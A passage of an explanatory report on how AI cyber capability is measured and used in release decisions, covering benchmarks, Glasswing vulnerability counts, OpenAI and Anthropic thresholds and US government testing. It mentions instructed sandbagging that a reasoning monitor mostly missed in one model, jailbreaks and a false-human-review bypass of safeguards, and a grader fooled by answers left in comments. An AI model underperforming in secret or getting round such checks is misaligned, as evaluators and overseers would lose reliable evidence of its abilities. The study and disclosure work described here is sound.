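| Removal of unsolvable tasks | Higher, because the model no longer fails tasks that nobody could solve |
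| Explicit limits on scope | Lower if the model relied on prohibited routes, higher if it now wastes less time on them |
| Monitor that ends runs | Lower if stopped runs count as failures |

Suppose a model would succeed in 80% of runs, and a monitor stops 5% of all runs at random. If stopped runs count as failures, the model's score falls to 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. If the monitor instead mostly stops runs that were about to succeed by cheating, most of the lost points would not have been evidence of skill. Readers can tell these cases apart if testers publish the number of stopped runs and the reason for each stop.

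AISI ran Zero Energy offline for all three OpenAI models it tested, so internet access does not explain the difference between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing those results with scores from AISI's older, internet-connected ranges is much less reliable, because both the network and the agents' access to outside help changed.

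## What vetted users find in real software

Most benchmarks use known bugs, so a grader can check a model's answer. Real software has no complete list of bugs to check against, so the evidence is a count of what a model found, and people have to check each finding. Most of this evidence exists because the model's developer gave selected organizations early or less restricted access, and much of it reaches the public through that developer.

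A headline count may include candidates (suspected vulnerabilities nobody has checked), findings a person has confirmed, or only bugs the software's maintainers have fixed. These totals can differ by a factor of 60.

### Project Glasswing's counts

The largest vulnerability counts come from Project Glasswing, whose partners used Claude Mythos Preview. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, Logan Graham of Anthropic said partners had found "many thousands" of vulnerabilities of estimated high or critical severity within weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported a total of more than 10,000 after one month. One partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'.

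By October, the partners' total for April to July had reached at least 129,000 "verified" vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high if partners that found more vulnerabilities were more likely to respond. The partners verified the vulnerabilities themselves, so outsiders cannot check the total.

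Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are better documented. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that quotes the dashboard as it stood then. The November figures come from the current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
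|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic sends the firms the most serious-looking ones first. Anthropic skipped this review for 3,225 of the 5,087 reports and sent them directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unreviewed findings.

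Only 12% of the reported bugs have been patched, but this is weak evidence that the others are unimportant, because many maintainers are volunteers and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to scan their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for a volunteer.

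### What maintainers accept

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Maintainers apply a stricter test by asking whether the bug is a security problem in their software.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, judged that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. The confirmation rate among the 25 assessed reports was therefore 24%. The reports came from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that leaves the checking to maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) explains that Anthropic introduced the service because its human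 reviewers could not keep up. One project can't represent the 680 that have received reports, and some of the 19 may be ordinary bugs. But the gap between 94% and 24% shows how much the confirmation rate depends on who checks the reports and what they count.

Severity ratings also drop when people review them. By May, the outside firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 bugs that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62.4%. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for bugs that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Both comparisons suggest that only about six in ten of the bugs Claude rates high or critical would keep that rating after review.

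Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, has audited Glasswing since April. Some of his other criticisms are weaker. He reports that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November. That matches its public ledger, which marks 217 findings as fixed, but the total of patched bugs on its dashboard rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629. Anthropic does not explain the difference. The ledger may lag because most details of a finding stay hidden in it until the finding's disclosure period ends.

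He also treats the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found the bugs first, but Anthropic defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of its own findings. The duplicates are still a problem for anyone who cites the headline number, because they make up 23% of the ledger's 7,349 entries. If the unreviewed candidates repeat each other as often, the 37,966 candidates represent far fewer distinct bugs.

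VulnCheck attributes 442 entries in the CVE list to Anthropic and knows of two that attackers have exploited. Garrity thinks this undermines the claim that such models are dangerous. However, attackers are likely to exploit few bugs when defenders find them first and report them privately, so the low rate is weak evidence of what attackers could do with the same model.

### Claims that only the developer can support

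OpenAI's best-documented discovery with GPT-5.6-Cyber is CVE-2026-15903, a V8 integer-conversion flaw that OpenAI disclosed in August. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15903* (2026), the public record filed by Google's Chrome team, confirms that the flaw was real and let a remote attacker run code inside a sandbox. Google rated its severity High and fixed it in July. The record doesn't include who found the flaw, so the evidence for the model's role is OpenAI's own account.

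| OpenAI's claim | Public confirmation |
|---|---|
| A memory flaw in V8 | Google confirms the flaw and the fix, but the record credits nobody |
| A second V8 flaw that allows escape from the heap sandbox | OpenAI gives no separate identifier |
| At least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system | None, product not named |
| Three critical flaws in a popular database | None, product not named |
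| Over 400 flaws in a popular operating system kernel that can lead to higher privileges | None, product not named |

Researchers normally keep details such as product names and identifiers private until a patch is ready, and OpenAI said in August that it was working with partners and open-source developers on disclosure. But without those details, outsiders can't tell how many of the 400 kernel flaws are distinct, or how many an attacker could use.

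Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) credits OpenAI more clearly for another bug, a high-severity Chrome flaw that OpenAI Codex Security reported in August. It does not name the model. The listing confirms that OpenAI's security work finds real Chrome bugs, but doesn't show that the work required a restricted model.

Anthropic made a similar claim in October. According to Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*, the company says an unreleased research model found flaws in Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux and turned them into working exploits. In Chrome, it combined four bugs so that loading a web page on an ordinary Mac launched a program outside the browser's sandbox. Anthropic counts 62 CVE entries for Chrome alone, all rated high or critical severity. Outsiders can use these identifiers to check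 that the bugs exist, but nobody has independently reproduced the exploits.

### AISI's search of its own cloud

AISI's small field test is useful because AISI doesn't sell models. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for security mistakes in the institute's research platform. They worked on a staging copy with the same defenses as the live system but no real data. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine and tried to reach other people's data or credentials.

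AISI tried three methods: a commercial coding agent reviewed the platform's source code, an autonomous agent probed the running system, and a security researcher directed the model and approved every action.

The code review was the easiest to start and produced the most "high" and "critical" reports, but many described problems that were minor or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and others were blocked by protections elsewhere in the code that the model had not checked. Only experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this method took the most human time.

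Both of the other methods uncovered a serious flaw that AISI had not known about. By linking five steps, an ordinary user could access other users' workloads and data without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack using under £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. Neither figure includes staff time.

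The exercise also tested real defenses, which most benchmarks leave out. A basic commercial alert system detected nothing, but a more advanced monitor flagged some of the agent's behavior, including its repeated attempts to assume credentials.

AISI reports that every model found something worth fixing. It does not name the models, give the number of confirmed issues or false alarms, or say which cyber safeguards were active. The case is therefore good evidence that current models can find an unknown, complicated flaw in a working cloud system, but it doesn't show how models or access levels rank.

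### XBOW's comparison with other models

None of these cases shows how much better one model is than another. XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, compared Mythos Preview with other models at Anthropic's invitation. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a test on open-source web applications, each frozen at a version with a known vulnerability. An agent passed only if it demonstrated a working exploit for the vulnerability within 80 actions.

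Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models also had the source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller. According to The Decoder, XBOW's chart shows about 11 finds per miss for Mythos Preview and 7.5 for GPT-5.5. A model with *o* finds per miss has a success rate of *o*/(1 + *o*), so these figures correspond to success rates of about 92% and 88%, a gap that looks larger when expressed as finds per miss.

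XBOW also found that the models did worse without the live website than without the source code, even though every vulnerability in the set was visible in the code. Mythos Preview did better than the other models without the site, which fits XBOW's view that reading code is the model's greatest strength. Its judgment was less impressive, and it tended to overstate how much its findings mattered, as the Glasswing severity ratings also suggest. When asked whether scripts were safe to run on a target site, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6.

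When XBOW adjusted its benchmark results for estimated running costs, giving GPT-5.5 more time was often better value than using Mythos Preview.

XBOW has an interest in some of these conclusions because it sells software that connects models to live websites and argues that models need such software to reach their potential. The comparison between models is less affected, since XBOW can use any of them in its product. But XBOW tested the models on known bugs with its own tools, so the results don't show how much more each model would find in unexamined software.

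### Whether smaller models find the same bugs

Within two days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE argued that much cheaper models could do a large part of the same work. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small or inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, the relevant code for vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. One of these vulnerabilities was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight models that Fort tested found it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

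But the models did not have to search for the flaw, because Fort gave them the vulnerable function and told them that a particular length value came from the network, which came close to pointing out the mistake. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this help made the test much easier than what Mythos Preview did. Fort acknowledges that his experiments do not show that small models can find and exploit the flaw on their own, but he argues that a well-designed scaffold could narrow the search for them.

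In a follow-up test, Fort gave six of the models both the vulnerable function and the repaired one, three times each. They flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs, but also wrongly flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was right every time.

This error rate would make searching a whole program impractical. If one function in 1,000 is vulnerable, a model that flags every vulnerable function and two thirds of the sound ones would raise 666 false alarms for one real bug. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because ordinary functions look less like vulnerable ones than repaired functions do, but a scaffold would still have to remove most of the false alarms before the results were useful.

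The models differed more clearly on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. GPT-OSS-120b worked out the full chain of reasoning, while Qwen3 32B, which had detected the FreeBSD flaw, classified the code as secure. When the security company Vidoc also tried to reproduce the OpenBSD discovery, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs and GPT-5.4 never did, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

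The models in Fort's test fell further behind on exploitation. The FreeBSD flaw leaves room for only about 304 bytes of attack code, and Mythos Preview's exploit needed more than 1,000, so the model spread the work over 15 requests. None of the small models suggested that method. Some proposed other approaches, but Fort did not test whether they worked.

In its May update, Anthropic does not mention AISLE but responds to the general argument. It accepts that many publicly available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but maintains that they can't find the most sophisticated ones or exploit them as well as Mythos Preview can. The update's best field evidence comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The comparison involves the same product and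 organization, but part of the increase could still come from a better scaffold, a larger budget or more staff time.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details. The criticism is stronger than the denial, since outsiders can't check most of Glasswing's results. XBOW's finding that Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 under the same conditions counts against the denial.

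The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Finding serious bugs did not require Mythos. AISLE says its system, which uses models from several companies, had already earned 15 CVE credits in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and over 180 across more than 30 projects. AISLE has a commercial reason to publicize this record, but the credits are public and maintainers have to accept them.

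AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on AISI's short tasks as the best models released four months earlier, including Opus 4.6. AISI warns that this result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview. Judging by the replications, Mythos Preview's remaining advantage is mostly in searching large codebases unaided and building difficult exploits.

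### From a count of bugs to a capability

The number of bugs a team finds depends on more than the model. As a rough formula,

confirmed findings = code searched × bugs per unit of code × share found and confirmed

Only the last term reflects the model's skill, and it also reflects the scaffold and the people using the model. Two teams with equally good models could report 100 and 1,000 bugs because one searched ten times as much code. A reader can't work out what share of the bugs the model missed without knowing how many there were.

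Glasswing partners are also unusual in that they maintain large, important codebases and have security teams that can direct the model and discard its mistakes. Several told Anthropic that they now find bugs more than ten times as fast, though some of that gain may come from assigning more people to the search. An organization without such a security team might get a long list of reports it cannot check.

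Unsuccessful searches rarely become public. OpenAI wrote that it had studied V8 extensively with GPT-5.6-Cyber, but did not say how many runs produced nothing. A developer could search ten products, find an impressive bug in one, and accurately publish only that result, and readers would not know about the other nine.

None of these reports compares the same model searching the same software with default safeguards and with reduced ones, so they cannot isolate the effect of access. SpecterOps, which had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, told OpenAI that the model needed less than a day for tasks that earlier models had failed to complete over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. SpecterOps credited both better reasoning and fewer refusals, so its account does not show how much of the improvement came from access rather than skill.

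A confirmed discovery proves that a model, with whatever help it had, could find that bug at least once. If the bug was previously unknown, the model can't have memorized the answer, whereas memorization is a common worry with benchmarks based on public vulnerabilities.

### The cost of a confirmed finding

Field results can also show what a useful discovery costs, including the work of rejecting false ones. Let *M* be the amount spent on the model, *n* the number of candidates, *h* the cost of reviewing each one and *v* the share that turn out to be valid. The cost per confirmed finding is

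(*M* + *n* · *h*) / (*n* · *v*)

Suppose a team spends $1,000 on a model that produces 100 candidate findings, and an expert's review of each one costs $200. If 94% are valid, as in the security firms' reviews, each confirmed finding costs about $223. If 24% are valid, as among curl's assessed reports, each costs $875. In both cases the model accounts for about 5% of the spending, so a cheaper model that produces more false alarms could cost more overall.

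None of the published cases gives all four numbers. AISI comes closest: it reports its token costs and found that the noisiest method took the most staff time. Glasswing's dashboard gives the number of candidates and the share of reviewed candidates that were valid, but not what Anthropic spent on running the models or paying the security firms.

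## How cyber results feed release decisions

Developers use cyber tests to decide whether to release a model, who can use it and which safeguards it needs. OpenAI makes these decisions under its Preparedness Framework, a policy from December 2023 that defines levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level for cybersecurity needs extra safeguards at release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

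### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

A model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It can do this by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in many hardened, critical systems and write working exploits for them, at all severity levels and without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Neither definition quantifies terms such as "many", so assigning the level requires some judgment. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

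| Date in 2026 | Model | OpenAI's judgment | Main published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | It passed all three of OpenAI's tests for High |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | High, not Critical | It wrote no critical-severity exploit for hardened software |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | High, not Critical | A short statement in the launch post |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | It broke into a hardened browser and operating system |
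| September | GPT-6 Sol | High, not Critical | It performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol |

GPT-6 Cyber, the specialized model that followed in November, also has a Critical rating, according to UA.News.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: High as a precaution

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past cyber incidents that caused severe harm required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI tested these skills with, respectively, professional-level CTFs, a cyber range, and CVE-Bench, which covers known flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the threshold on all three tests.

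OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because its cyber range has no defenders and CVE-Bench covers only web applications. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman, less cautiously, described it as the first OpenAI model to hit "high" for cybersecurity.

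The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. But on CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to test consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. Each model attempted 34 challenges three times, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be due to chance. The rating therefore makes more sense as a precaution than as evidence of a jump in ability.

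The rating also changed what users could get from the model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers sent high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. An outsider with default access who tested GPT-5.3-Codex on exploit writing could have measured GPT-5.2 instead.

### GPT-5.6: ruling out Critical

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on a newer, harder set of CTFs, so the test was saturated. To find out whether the model was Critical, OpenAI gave it a large amount of computing power and had it look for vulnerabilities in widely used, hardened software. The model did not produce a working critical-severity exploit for any project in its standard configuration. OpenAI concluded that Sol was not Critical, and applied the same conclusion to two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, because they did worse on other tests.

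A failure is weaker evidence than a success. A model that could break a quarter of all such projects would have about a 6% chance of failing on all ten projects in a random sample. More time or a better scaffold might also have changed the result.

Ruling out a level also assumes that the model performs as well as it can. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers told models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning detected this nearly every time in GPT-5.6 Sol, but less than 11% of the time in Astra. This does not show that Astra would underperform without being told to. Hidden underperformance could not have lowered Astra's rating, since it received the highest level, but it is a more serious problem for later models that OpenAI judges to be below a threshold.

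OpenAI published much less evidence for GPT-5.6-Cyber. In its August launch post, OpenAI said the model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on some of the tasks it was trained for, but not by enough to be rated Critical. It also credited the model with the discoveries in V8 and an operating system kernel. These claims may be compatible with a High rating, because Critical requires a model to work without human help and the post does not show how much OpenAI's researchers contributed.

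A system card could clear this up. OpenAI promised one "at a later date" but does not appear to have published it, although search indexes could have missed it if it is recent.

### GPT-6 Astra: Critical, then released

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, but it gave no scores. It paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would test the model with government agencies and AI safety organizations.

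On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. By then it had retired its CTFs and CVE-Bench because they were saturated. It had also replaced VulnLMP, its earlier benchmark for the Critical level, with newer benchmarks and expert-led trials. In one new test, models try to break out of software similar to OpenAI's internal systems. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

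The expert-led trials are the most direct evidence for the rating. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system kernel, web access, and up to 64 subagents. Experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the public version. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

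Irregular's results fit the rating less well. Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The results may differ because the targets were different or because Irregular's tests had no public internet access.

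OpenAI's successes are stronger evidence than Irregular's failures, because a single success shows that such an attack is possible. But two detailed cases are weak support for a claim about "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI has withheld the product names because some systems may remain unpatched. AISI's Zero Energy tests later provided independent evidence that Astra can take over a hardened network from inside, but the results came out in November, two months after the release.

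OpenAI released Astra for broad use on 3 September with its full cyber safeguards on, having judged that they sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It initially reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could also stop long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and that a flagged task in the API ends.

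### How Anthropic uses its results

The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but listed cyber operations only as a capability to keep assessing. Anthropic's 2026 system cards compare new models with earlier ones, mostly with safeguards off, and the company seems to base its access rules on those comparisons.

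Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 only at finding vulnerabilities, and its default filters allow searches of source code but not exploit generation. Setting limits this way can match them to particular skills more closely than a single High or Critical rating can. But without a public threshold, outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped a release.

Anthropic's release conditions have also changed after launch. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were temporarily restricted in June, soon after their release. Anthropic later redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier that blocks a reported attack technique. This suggests that the restriction on Fable 5 came from concern about its safeguards rather than a new estimate of its cyber capability. The classifier explains less about the restriction on Mythos 5, which does not have Fable 5's cyber filters.

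### Circular reasoning about restricted models

Releasing a dangerous model in restricted form can lead to circular reasoning. Tests with reduced safeguards show that the model is dangerous, so the developer restricts access and cites those restrictions to justify the release. Most outsiders can then test only the restricted version, which scores poorly. Someone reading their results might conclude that the developer exaggerated the danger and that the restrictions are unnecessary, even though the restrictions caused the low scores.

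OpenAI's figures show how large this effect could be. The scores it charted when it announced Astra's Critical rating reflect Daybreak Blue access, not default access. Blue raises Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% on requests to create proof-of-concept exploits, and from 7.4% to 76.9% on requests for red-team work. If Astra succeeded on 80% of the proof-of-concept requests it completed, a tester would measure a success rate of about 74% (0.92 × 0.8) with Blue and about 2% (0.024 × 0.8) with default access.

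At the end of November, most Blue customers still had only default access to Astra. OpenAI's published scores therefore describe a setting that even most verified users could not test.

These completion rates, like OpenAI's earlier ones, do not hold on every benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol completes only 5% of the same proof-of-concept (PoC) requests by default, but it apparently solved most of CyberBench's PoC tasks.

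The release decision need not be circular, because it depends on two separate claims, that the model is dangerous without limits and that the limits hold. Anyone with default access can test the second claim by looking for jailbreaks. OpenAI also hired four private companies to look for them, and gave the companies extra feedback on which safeguard had blocked each attempt. The companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. In its own searches, OpenAI did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and it added protections against them.

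OpenAI has published only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards, because the details could help attackers. Outsiders therefore rely on OpenAI for much of the evidence on both claims. Irregular and AISI can measure the model's ability more directly, but only with access that OpenAI grants.

A developer that counts refusals as failures could also wrongly conclude that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI avoids this in its biology tests by calculating a second score that counts refusals as successes. On one test with an 80% threshold, Astra scored 63.33% before this adjustment and 90.00% after it. The adjusted score is an upper limit on the model's ability, not an estimate of it, but it keeps refusals from making a dangerous model look safe.

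### Testing by the US government

The US government can test some models before release, under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with CAISI when the Trump administration expanded the program in May 2026 to include Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Rozen and Godoy reported for Reuters that OpenAI was working with CAISI to test GPT-5.5-Cyber, and that Anthropic had provided unreleased models and documentation of its safety mechanisms.

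Most of the findings the companies published concern weak safeguards. For example, CAISI's work with Anthropic showed that a user could get around the company's protections by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the request, a flaw Anthropic fixed.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a second, classified process. According to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to create tests of advanced cyber capability, and also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks developers to give it such models for up to 30 days before trusted partners, such as critical infrastructure companies, receive them.

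Developers can decline to participate. The executive order disclaims any power to require a license or advance approval, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The order is a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Congressman Don Beyer criticized the voluntary approach.

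In August a White House official said the agencies had completed the framework on time and that talks about next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check how hard they are, which safeguards are active or how a model did.

Critics of this secrecy include the advocacy group Protect Democracy. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies had been sued over how little they had revealed about their testing. It is unclear how the agencies have answered the suit. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tasks secret, since developers could train on published ones and attackers could learn from them. The case is weaker for withholding basic facts such as which safeguards were on.

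The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, also assess the models. These centers have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for funding, so they could check the NSA's work without making the test tasks public, though people outside government would still have to trust results they could not see. The paper also criticizes the lack of public criteria for choosing trusted partners and proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish them.

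## How to compare results across models and setups

Two scores are directly comparable if their evaluation notes describe the same conditions. If the conditions differ, the scores can still show which model is stronger when the difference favors the lower-scoring model. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that the company's open-weight model, CWM, solved 25% of Cybench's 40 tasks, counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. The best models had reached 82% on Cybench by November 2025, so CWM was clearly behind them unless their scores came from far more than ten attempts per task.

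Usually the direction is less obvious, and the reader has to check the conditions one at a time.

### The checkpoint

In May 2026, OpenAI seemed to have caught up with Anthropic in cyber capability. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills, Axios reported. Within weeks of the announcement, GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks and on the cyber range The Last Ones.

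Epoch AI explained in June why this comparison was misleading. Some of the first tests used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Project Glasswing's partners received a much stronger version in April. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and measured how far each model was ahead of the trend since early 2025. The April version was about seven months ahead (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

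Saturated tests also hid the difference. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks have descriptions too vague to identify the right vulnerability, so it treats 95% as the highest possible score and suspects the true limit is lower. A better model has little room to show its advantage on such a test. ExploitGym leaves much more room. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 60–70% of the benchmark's vulnerabilities allow code execution, so Epoch AI sets the limit at 65%. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all the tasks and 27% of those Epoch AI considers possible.

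According to Anthropic, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when the company released the model. ExploitBench and ExploitGym later showed a difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview demonstrated an average of 9.90 of ExploitBench's 16 capabilities, compared with 5.51 for GPT-5.5.

Default filters may have lowered GPT-5.5's ExploitBench score, but Mythos Preview also led on ExploitGym, where the researchers had removed both models' safeguards. Together, these results are good evidence that Mythos Preview is better at exploitation than GPT-5.5.

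Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding vulnerabilities. At 21 notable organizations, the number of published high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same bugs with that much spending.

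Anthropic's own OSS-Fuzz test is the closest thing to an unsaturated test of this skill, but its published results conflict. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's Mythos 5 system card, in which Claude Opus 4.8 caused a crash on 61.5% of targets, while the Opus 5 system card gives 38.5%. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so one of them may be the share of targets without a crash. If 61.5% is right, Opus 5's crash rate is about 18 points higher than Opus 4.8's, instead of 41.

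### Access level, refusals and fallback

The access level can affect results as much as the choice of model. On Vals AI's November leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 ranks 40th with default access and ninth with verified access.

A note should also give the number of refused tasks and explain how the tester scored them. Counting fallback answers as failures, for example, moved Claude Fable 5 from second place to 94th on a science test.

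Even a published count can miss some refusals. In Meta's report, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on how to solve a CTF instead of solving it. Meta describes these answers as possible "soft refusals". A tester who counts only explicit refusals would attribute all of them to a lack of skill. The model had the best overall Cybench score of the four Meta compared, but it solved none of the hard tasks, and the other three solved one each. Soft refusals may have contributed, but a difference of one task could easily be due to chance.

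### The scaffold

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, measured how much of a result came from the scaffold. They wrote a C program of about 550 lines with nine planted vulnerabilities, each of a different type, and safe uses of risky functions meant to cause false alarms. They then used a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) to search the program in two setups.

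In the full setup, several copies of the model with different roles read the code, with help from pattern-matching rules that flagged suspicious lines. The scaffold also ran the program on many inputs, starting from examples the researchers wrote by hand, while a sanitizer recorded crashes. This setup found all nine vulnerabilities.

For the second setup, the researchers removed the rules, the handwritten inputs and a step that corrected the model's labels. The model got credit only if it cited a vulnerable line or wrote an input that triggered the bug. It cited two of the nine lines and triggered none of the bugs. Some of its inputs were placeholder text.

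The first result came almost entirely from conventional tools, so it does not show that a tiny model can find every bug in a program. Inputs from the rules and the handwritten examples accounted for seven of the nine findings, and the only finding credited to the model's reading of the code duplicated one from another component.

Riegler and colleagues refined the scaffold over five versions against the same nine bugs, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other software. They also tested only one size of model, and a frontier model might need much less help. An early version of their grading code produced a false score of 100% because it read the answers from comments in the program.

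Some evidence suggests that scaffolds matter for stronger models too. Riegler and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which the same model scored from about 20% to 80% on 89 command-line tasks, depending on the scaffold.

Giving every model the same scaffold makes a comparison simpler, but the scaffold may suit some models better than others. For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues ran most models in their developers' own scaffolds: Claude in Claude Code, GPT in Codex CLI and Gemini in Gemini CLI. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 ran in Claude Code, another developer's scaffold. ExploitGym's results therefore rank combinations of models and scaffolds.

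Messages that a model receives during a run are also part of the setup. On ExploitBench, occasional nudges raised Mythos Preview's full exploits from 18 to 21 and GPT-5.5's from none to two, according to The Decoder. The ranking stayed the same.

### Token and time budgets

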